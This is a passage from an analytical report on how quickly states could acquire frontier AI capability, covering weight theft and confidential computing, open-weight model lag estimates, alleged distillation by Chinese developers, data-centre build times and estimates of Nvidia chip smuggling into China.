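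The Fireworks case gives a rare look at how slowly news of a break-in can travel. The software company Notion, one of the customers, learned of the incident on 2 November, nine days after the second break-in. Fireworks took another four days to warn Notion that the attackers might have reached its customers' data, even though Fireworks had already hired outside investigators and the attackers showed no sign of wanting to stay hidden for years.

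A state would want to keep the theft secret, and copying a model leaves the original in place, so no missing file would reveal it. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also states that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, but the study it cites is about undisclosed software flaws, so the claim needs some caution. A developer that does discover a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and a government may classify what it knows.

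If most thefts stay secret, the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a state has or hasn't stolen a frontier model, and that a successful theft has a one in ten chance of becoming public. Hearing of no theft should then lower their estimate that one has happened from 50 to 47 per cent. If the chance of a theft becoming public were four in five, the estimate should fall to 17 per cent. The experts' remarks suggest that one in ten is nearer the truth for capable states.

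Chinese companies have reportedly tried to train on American models' answers, which is another small clue that they don't have those models' weights. A company with the stolen weights of a leading model would have less need to collect its answers through thousands of queries. But a spy service might keep a stolen model to itself, and its country's companies would then go on collecting answers as before.

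Criminals seem content to steal access to models rather than the models themselves. Greig cites Google's security researchers, who describe gangs that hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access. Some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a day. These gangs need no chips of their own, but they lose access as soon as the victim revokes the stolen credentials.

### Weights on another state's soil

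When a state hosts a foreign company's data centre, its courts can order the operator to hand over what is on the machines, its police can enter the building, and its army can occupy it. Most of RAND's analysis instead assumes a foreign state working in secret, but RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their model weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

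How fast a state could take a model without permission depends on its law and on whether the government respects that law. A court order that the company can appeal might take months to enforce, while soldiers could hold the data center within hours. The state would also gain the chips, power supply and cooling, but it would give up any chance of secrecy. The developer would stop sending updates and new models, and the chip supplier's government could block replacements. These losses would deter a state that depends on foreign chips unless it valued that one model very highly.

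American companies make this problem more common by selling packages to governments that want AI under domestic control. A government may insist on local hosting only to keep its data under its own law, but if the developer agrees, the government also gains physical control over the weights, which it would not have if the service ran from abroad. Each extra site must also be guarded. Developers can limit the number of sites that hold the weights, but knowledge of how to train models spreads through documents and people and, in RAND's view, is far harder to contain.

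The United States is in the strongest position as a host, since it has over half of the world's computing capacity and the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its order of June 2026 showed how quickly Anthropic would comply with its own government, although the order did not involve seizing any of the company's weights.

### Encryption and guarded hardware

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file well. If police seize the disks but the keys are in another country, the data is useless to them. The weights are more vulnerable while the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt them to calculate with them.

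Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. Before the owner's key server releases the key, the processor must supply a cryptographic signature showing that it is genuine and is running approved software. The data centre's operator can then run the model without being able to read the weights. If a government seizes the building, the owner can withhold the key, so the model won't restart after the machines lose power. Soldiers who kept the power on might keep using the model for a while, but they would not have a copy they could use elsewhere.

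RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that developers should adopt confidential computing next. In mid-2024, RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for production use. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as work to be done. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked the field's tasks by importance, placing confidential computing fourth and a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module to hold the weights eighth.

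RAND had proposed a similar module, modelled on the sealed devices in which banks and other firms keep their most important cryptographic keys. The weights would stay inside, and only the model's answers would come out. This is hard to engineer for a large model. Kimi K3 needs at least sixteen H200 chips, and the protection would have to cover all of them and the links between them. The buyer must also trust whoever made the hardware. A host state that holds the machines can spend as long as it likes trying to open them, without worrying about being noticed. RAND lists defeating hardware protection among the 38 ways to get at weights. The module also could not stop an outsider from training another model on the answers.

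Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a political task first. They wanted the US government to set out how it would deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. But a threat to retaliate works only if the victim can discover the theft and identify the thief, and a capable state would spend much of its effort on preventing that. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that the company would gain from some of the recommendations, though deterrence is not one of its products.

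The surest protection is to disconnect the weights from the outside world. SL5 requires this for every copy that is not serving customers, and Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving customers at that level. A developer that took its best model offline could still use it for its own research, but would lose the income that pays for its next model.

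## How long does it take to reproduce a model without its weights?

A state that can neither license a closed model nor steal it can still try to make one as good. "Reproducing" a model can mean three things. A developer can repeat the original training run, which requires the original data, code and settings. It can match a capability by training a different model, using its own methods, until that model does the same work about as well. Or it can distil the original model by training another one on its answers.

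Few outsiders have the data and code needed to reproduce a leading closed model exactly, and a state rarely needs to. Most of the evidence about speed is therefore about how long it takes to match a model's performance, with or without some distillation.

### The time on the chips

Once a developer has a cluster, the main calculation takes a fairly predictable time:

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (chips × effective FLOP per second per chip)

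A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ of them. That was the largest estimate Epoch had published by September 2025. An Nvidia H100 can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips. If each chip manages an effective 4 × 10¹⁴, a cluster of 100,000 needs

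5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

The same sum works for other models and smaller clusters. All the times below are calculated from Epoch's estimates of total FLOP.

| Model | Total FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 years | 6 months | 19 days |
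| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9 months | 28 days | 3 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 months | 17 days | 2 days |

Epoch calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, so those rows could be far from the true values. The estimates in the right-hand column are also optimistic, because chips spend more time waiting for one another as a cluster grows.

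The formula covers only one successful run. Before that run, engineers have to collect and clean the data, and they train many small models to find settings that work. Some large runs also fail and have to restart. If the experiments and failures use as much computing as the final run, the total computing time on the same cluster rises from 145 days to 290.

After the main run, developers train the model further, then test it and fix problems. During reinforcement learning, the chips usually run at a lower effective speed because they spend much of their time generating practice answers. A team that has never trained a large model will probably make more false starts than an experienced one, and extra chips only partly make up for that.

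### How far behind the followers are

A more practical measure is how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed models. Epoch AI calculated this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap between that date and the day in question averaged four months. Epoch had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

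CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for an earlier American model of similar ability. For V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

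In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it to GPT-5.2, which is six months older. On hacking tasks alone, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also looked only at hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. In a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

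| Measured by | Open model | Lag | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months on average | Many subjects |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Five subjects, some tests unpublished |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Four subjects, some tests unpublished |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Hacking only |

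Later estimates fall in the upper part of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Why the figures differ

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91 on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps unpublished, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or train it on the answers by accident. Public tests also become too easy, and when every good model scores above 90 per cent, their scores can't differ by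 much.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use an open model through an outside host, and a badly configured host lowers the score. That is less of a worry with CAISI's figures, because CAISI ran the models on its own rented servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results.

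The choice of starting date can change the answer by months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind if we count from GPT-5, which it could match, and five if we count from Gemini 3 Pro, by which time the frontier had passed Kimi's level. CAISI and AISI count from the older model that the new one resembles, while Epoch counts from when the frontier passed the new model's level.

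Epoch also used a lenient test for catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag on the same data grew from four months to six.

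All these measurements probably understate how far the followers are behind the best existing model, because closed developers sometimes withhold their strongest models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

For a state that wants a general model, I think six to eight months is a more reliable estimate than four, because the unpublished tests are closer to the work a ministry would give the model.

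### Why a newcomer would take longer

The lag between two releases does not measure how long the second model took to make. Two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which slightly passed it by Epoch AI's scores. Both companies had been working for years and happened to finish close together.

Z.ai's history helps show how much earlier work a six-month lag depends on. According to CAISI, researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, and it released its first GLM model in March 2021. GLM-5.2 came out more than five years later. By then the company had built up staff, data, software and a long series of earlier models, all of which a newcomer would have to assemble.

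xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is probably the quickest well-known case of a new entrant catching up with a leading developer. About two years later it released Grok 4, which scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. But xAI had billions of dollars, hired people from the leading laboratories, and could buy as many American chips as Nvidia would sell it, so two years is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

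The published lags are also measured using the best open model, or one of the best, from a field of many developers, so the averages leave out teams that fell further behind or gave up. A state starting its own programme can't know in advance whether it will do as well as the developers that were measured.

### Learning from someone else's model

Distillation may be one reason the followers stay so close. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

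In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account would not necessarily have looked suspicious.

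OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the House of Representatives, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The company said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers. The journal concludes that engineering alone doesn't explain the efficiency of Chinese models.

The US government also made accusations after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, and threatened sanctions. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to the Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he claimed that the company had built an internal platform that switched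 between methods of access to avoid detection.

Moonshot had not publicly replied by the next day, according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington calling the allegations "entirely unfounded". Beijing had earlier credited China's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that independent researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

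The timing gives good reason to doubt that Fable was Kimi K3's main source. Fable came out in June, the Commerce Department's order cut off foreign users from 12 June until July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A common rule of thumb is that the main training run takes six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it on an assumed 20 trillion tokens would require about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take 36 days on 10,000 H100s, so the run had very probably begun before Fable was available.

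The timing doesn't rule out a smaller role. Five thousand accounts, each sending 50 questions a day, could gather 3.4 million answers in two weeks, and Moonshot could have used them in a late stage of training. It could also have relied on answers from older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

If each of Moonshot's alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion. The main training run of a large model uses trillions, so the answers would amount to less than a thousandth of its training text. They could still matter a lot in the later stages of training, where a few good examples of how to solve a problem or use a tool help far more than ordinary web pages. Distillation on this scale would save a developer some of the work of producing such examples, but the developer would still need the cluster and the main run.

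Kimi K3's test results offer weaker evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, in which the model failed to reach the most serious level of attack on any of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. If Claude refused to write attack code, a distiller would have had no such answers to learn from. But Moonshot may also have trained the model less on this skill. CAISI cautions that its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on that one benchmark.

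A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the disputed answers and one without, and only the accused companies could run it. The result would matter for forecasts of speed, because American developers could lengthen the lag by blocking the followers' accounts if the followers depend heavily on distillation, but blocking them would have little effect otherwise.

### How methods spread

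Followers also save time by learning how the leaders train their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It notes that from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a 145-day run would take about 72 days on the same cluster eight months later, and about 18 days after two years.

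Much of this knowledge spreads legally. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a company that releases an open model also shows everyone its design. Other insights leak by accident, through a conference talk, a chat between friends or a glimpse of someone's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways an outsider could obtain such insights. The experts they consulted thought that human sources and careless procedures were highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

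Limits on outgoing data might delay a theft of weights for months, but they can't stop an employee from explaining a valuable trick in a few sentences. The RAND report instead recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people know the whole method. At the highest levels of protection, a company would have to vet its researchers as governments vet people with access to secrets, and restrict their travel and conversations. That would slow the company's own work, since researchers make progress partly by talking to one another.

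Leaked insights help an established Chinese laboratory far more than a ministry with no training team, because they are only useful to someone who can apply them. A paper may explain what worked without mentioning what failed, and engineers still need a computing cluster to adapt the method to their own data.

Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and took about one eighty-sixth of the computing, yet Epoch AI scores it slightly higher, at 148.2 to Grok 4's 147.4. If the computing needed for a given score halves every eight months, that would account for less than a factor of two over six months. Grok 4 may have used computing unusually inefficiently, the estimate of its computing may be too high, or Kimi K2.5 may do better on public tests than in real work. Distillation may also have helped. Whatever the mix of causes, the computing used for the most compute-intensive model is a poor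 guide to how much a capable follower needs.

### Which countries could do it

The United States can replace almost any model with another from its own industry. Between early February and early April 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch's index. If one of these companies had closed, the government could have switched to another's model the same day. China has several developers about half a year behind these four, and its main shortage is chips.

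Other countries have trained their own models, but on a much smaller scale. In May 2023 a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-40B, which Epoch AI estimates took about 1/88 as much computing as GPT-4. It scored 103.5, compared with 126.0 for GPT-4. The French company Mistral came closer with Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 121.2 and was released in April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4.

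Woodward and Rogoyski argue that small and middle powers can realistically control how they run and deploy models, as well as the associated data and rules. Almost none of them can afford to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. If a leading model costs 500 million dollars today, a leading model in three years would cost between 4 and 21 billion dollars.

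The cost of matching today's models falls in the meantime. At RAND's historical rate, the computing needed to match that 500-million-dollar model would cost about 22 million dollars three years from now, even if chips got no cheaper. A middle power could afford that, but its model would be three years out of date.

Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest that countries in a region pool their resources. A state with 10,000 H100s would need four years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but ten such states could do it in 145 days if their chips could work as one cluster. They would first have to agree on who pays, where the machines are located and who controls the weights, and those talks could easily take longer than the training.

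Most governments could reach the same level faster by downloading an open-weight model. A country with 10,000 H100s and an experienced team could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's in about a month of chip time, after perhaps a year or more of preparation. It could download V4 Pro within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the open-weight option is more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. For example, American sanctions on a Chinese developer could make its next model legally risky to use. A government that trains its own model avoids that risk and can choose the data, languages and safeguards, but its model will usually be weaker.

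## How fast can chips be moved and data centres built?

A state that wants to train its own large model, or serve one to a whole country, may need tens of thousands of chips. Aircraft can deliver that many in about a week. Preparing a building with enough power and cooling usually takes more than a year, so shipping time seldom determines when the chips can be used.

### A hundred thousand chips by air

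Nvidia's largest systems come as racks, cabinets about two and a half metres tall that each hold 72 connected chips. A hundred thousand chips fill 100,000 ÷ 72 = 1,389 racks. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives a weight of 1.36 tonnes for the model Nvidia showed in 2024. HPE, which sells racks of Nvidia's design, lists the newer model at 3,300 pounds, or 1.5 tonnes, including coolant. The total is therefore

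1,389 × 1.36 = 1,890 tonnes for the older racks, or 1,389 × 1.5 = 2,080 tonnes for the newer ones.

If a large freighter such as a Boeing 747-8 carries about 130 tonnes, the racks would need 15 or 16 flights. Five aircraft, each making a round trip every two days, could deliver them in a week. Crates, cables and switches would add to the load, but even doubling it would add only about a week.

Making the chips would not take long either. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 volume at 5.9 million AI chips, or about 16,000 a day, so this order equals six days of output. A new customer would wait longer because other buyers are ahead in the queue, and many countries also need an American export licence.

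### What the racks need on arrival

Each of the newer racks draws 132 kilowatts in normal use, according to HPE's specifications, so 1,389 of them draw 183 megawatts. HPE advises data centres to provide for peaks of 192 kilowatts a rack, or 267 megawatts in total. Cooling and other equipment need power too.

Fans alone cannot cool racks this dense. In Lenovo's version, liquid carries away about 90 per cent of the heat. Even with coolant supplied at 25°C, each rack needs 59 litres a minute, or 82,000 litres a minute for the whole cluster. Each cooling unit that HPE describes can serve up to eight racks, so the building needs at least 174 of them, along with pipes and a way to release the heat outdoors.

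Engineers then have to connect the racks. NVIDIA (2025) describes two networks in its user guide for the older model. Inside a rack, a system called NVLink makes the 72 chips act almost as one. Between racks, each chip has its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand connection, so engineers building a cluster of this size have to install and test about 100,000 connections between the chips and the first layer of switches. They then run trial jobs to find faulty parts, because one bad link can hold up thousands of chips.

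### The fastest build and the usual ones

The best-known fast build is Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It began with 100,000 H100 chips. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk's claim that the work took 122 days "from start to finish". NVIDIA, which helped build it and supplied the chips, gives the same figure and says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

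Neither company is a neutral source, and it is unclear when they started counting. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* describes the 19 days as the time to deploy all 100,000 chips, but NVIDIA said only that training had begun by then, which could have happened on part of the cluster. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, writes that the chips are in four halls of 25,000 each and mentions a rumour that the halls were not meant to run as a single system.

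xAI also had a head start, because the building already existed. It was a former Electrolux factory, which the appliance maker had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. According to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, the site already had 15 megawatts of power, and Musk had first received quotes of 18 to 24 months for building a data centre. Fifteen megawatts is only about a tenth of what a cluster of this size needs, going by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. The region's public power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, approved a supply of more than 100 megawatts, but Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* says that xAI's power schedule often ran ahead of the grid. Once the site was working, the company doubled the number of chips in about 92 days.

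A state trying to copy this approach would need a large empty building, a cooperative power company, temporary generators and chips ready to ship. Governments may find some of this easier than companies do, since they can waive permits or give a project priority on the grid.

Most large sites start from bare land. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a wider range in Epoch's database, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Quartz reported in May 2026 that xAI was aiming to bring its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, to one gigawatt in 12 months, the shortest schedule of five such projects due that year.

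Epoch AI dates the stages of construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. Satellite images don't show technicians installing racks inside a building, so Epoch's estimated build times assume that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless power or cooling equipment is still missing.

| What the figure times | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus: first rack to start of training | 19 days | Reported by NVIDIA |
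| Colossus: doubling the number of chips | About 92 days | Reported by xAI |
| Colossus: conversion of a factory for 100,000 chips | 122 days | Reported by xAI and NVIDIA |
| Finished roof to first operation | 150 days | Assumed by Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2: growth to one gigawatt | 12 months | Target reported by Quartz |
| Large sites: start of construction to operation | Just over 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch's database, reported by GlobeSt |

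Getting power can take longer than any of these. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* says the wait for a large new power supply in the United States has grown from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. Large transformers alone take most manufacturers two to four years to deliver.

Epoch's build times of under two years are this short partly because they start when builders clear the land, after the months or years spent looking for a site and applying for power. Some companies also save time by generating their own electricity or choosing a site that already has a power connection. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes one planned site in Lordstown, Ohio, next to a factory with a working substation. Lordstown has since banned further data centres, which limits that advantage.

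A state that builds slowly also falls behind the leaders. Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a state that took two years to build a site matching today's record would finish when the record was about eleven times higher.

The size of a country's grid limits how much it can host. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of American generating capacity and 2.5 per cent of China's, but 25 per cent of Japan's, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. All of these countries could still power a 100,000-chip cluster, which needs less than 0.3 gigawatts.

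### An American cluster in Abu Dhabi

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a joint AI campus near Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the full plan covers 26 square kilometres and up to five gigawatts. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. At 132 kilowatts a rack, that is enough power for at most 109,000 chips, about as many as in the freight example's shipment.

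The export licence took about six months. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. Those chips would use about 64 megawatts, a third of the first stage's capacity, so filling the rest would depend on other licences.

The first chips arrived about a year after the announcement. On 9 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first batch was in the country and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). An executive of Khazna Data Centers, the company handling construction, said that within about 12 months of the announcement the builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and started installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on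 track despite regional conflict* (2026).

Epoch assumes 150 days from finished roofs to first operation, so if the roofs were finished in May, operation would begin in October. In late October, The National still listed the 200 megawatts as expected that year and said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. So about 17 months after the announcement, there was no firm public evidence of a working cluster. Official statements also differ on its size. In June, Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that officials expected 500 megawatts by the end of the year, although 200 fits the two buildings better.

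Meanwhile, the Gulf had become a war zone. Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video. The Khazna executive said that construction continued without delays to deliveries because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already in weatherproof storage on the site. He has an interest in reassuring customers, but early delivery would protect a project if an airport or shipping route closed.

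The war may still slow the later stages. The National cites a Reuters report from September that the UAE was replacing the single five-gigawatt site with a network of smaller ones that would include underground facilities and air defences. Each site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and splitting a cluster can slow training.

The UAE's main advantage is that state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, including 3 for data centres. Stargate's first gigawatt would add almost 9 terawatt-hours a year at full load, and the whole campus would add about 44. A solar and battery project due in 2027 will supply one gigawatt around the clock, and a new gas plant will supply another. This might give the UAE enough power for the first phase without the wait for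 power that American data centres face, but the country has yet to build most of the power supply the full campus would need.

### Moving an installed cluster

The owner of a threatened data centre might want to fly the chips somewhere safer. There seems to be no public record of anyone dismantling a leading AI cluster and rebuilding it in another country, so we can only estimate how long this would take from equipment manuals and installation speeds.

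Technicians would first have to shut down the racks, drain the coolant and disconnect the power, pipes and network cables. Racks with water inside must stay above 5°C, but Lenovo ships new ones filled with pressurised nitrogen, and these can tolerate temperatures down to −40°C. Each of the 18 computing trays in a rack weighs 29 kilograms, and removing one requires a lift, an air compressor, a pump, coolant tanks and a spill kit. A few crews with that equipment might handle one rack easily, but 1,389 racks would need a large workforce.

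Lenovo tests each complete rack at the factory so that the customer can use it immediately. A rack removed in a hurry from another data centre would need new tests, and some connectors would probably fail in transit. If dismantling took two weeks, the flights one, and reinstallation three (slightly longer than the 19 days NVIDIA reported at Colossus), the move would take six weeks, provided that an empty hall with the same cooling and enough power was ready. Without such a hall, the chips would sit idle for a year or more.

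Moving a cluster might therefore make sense as a planned transfer between two prepared sites, but it would be a poor way to escape an invasion or seizure, because a host government could close the airport or stop the trucks. In the UAE, the reported response to Iranian threats has been to disperse and protect the data centres.

### How many chips smugglers move

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how quickly chips can reach a country that American rules cut off. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025. One H100e is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit that lets us add up different chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

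Chip smuggling seems to have grown quickly. Epoch's median estimates are 159,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure represents about 280,000 physical chips, or 23,000 a month. At that rate, smuggling 100,000 chips would take a little over four months. These are modelled estimates, since nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

Epoch's first method starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Its researchers added up the chips in public allegations from court cases and press investigations, and got about 282,000 H100e. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling.

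The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If 150,000 of the alleged H100e reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. The total is 188,000 if they detect 80 per cent and 1.5 million if they detect only 10 per cent. Epoch considered roughly this range of detection rates, and its diversion method gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

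Two unproven cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In the larger one, prosecutors announced in March 2026 the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a founder of the American server maker Supermicro. He is charged with organising a 2.5-billion-dollar scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

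The 2.5 billion dollars covers everything the front company allegedly bought. Prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth 510 million dollars reached China in April and May 2025, and they claim that most of the rest went there too. Epoch counts about 80,000 chips in the whole scheme, so the servers worth 510 million dollars would contain about 16,000. If the charges are true, a single network moved that many chips to China in two months.

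The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections found equipment equal to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, but this does not prove that they went to China. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Its second method starts with resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, but each could have handled anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Epoch then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100e and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

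Averaging the two methods produced the final, narrower range. It may be too narrow, because both methods rely partly on the same press investigations and could be wrong in the same direction. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, give similar totals. The three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's work and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from it.

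C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, searched trade records for individual shipments. It found 50 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

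That is about 30,000 dollars a chip. At the same price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, around a thousandth of Epoch's estimate. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the real flow, because it includes only chips named in the records. Its findings are good evidence of the routes, but they don't show whether the total is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million H100e.

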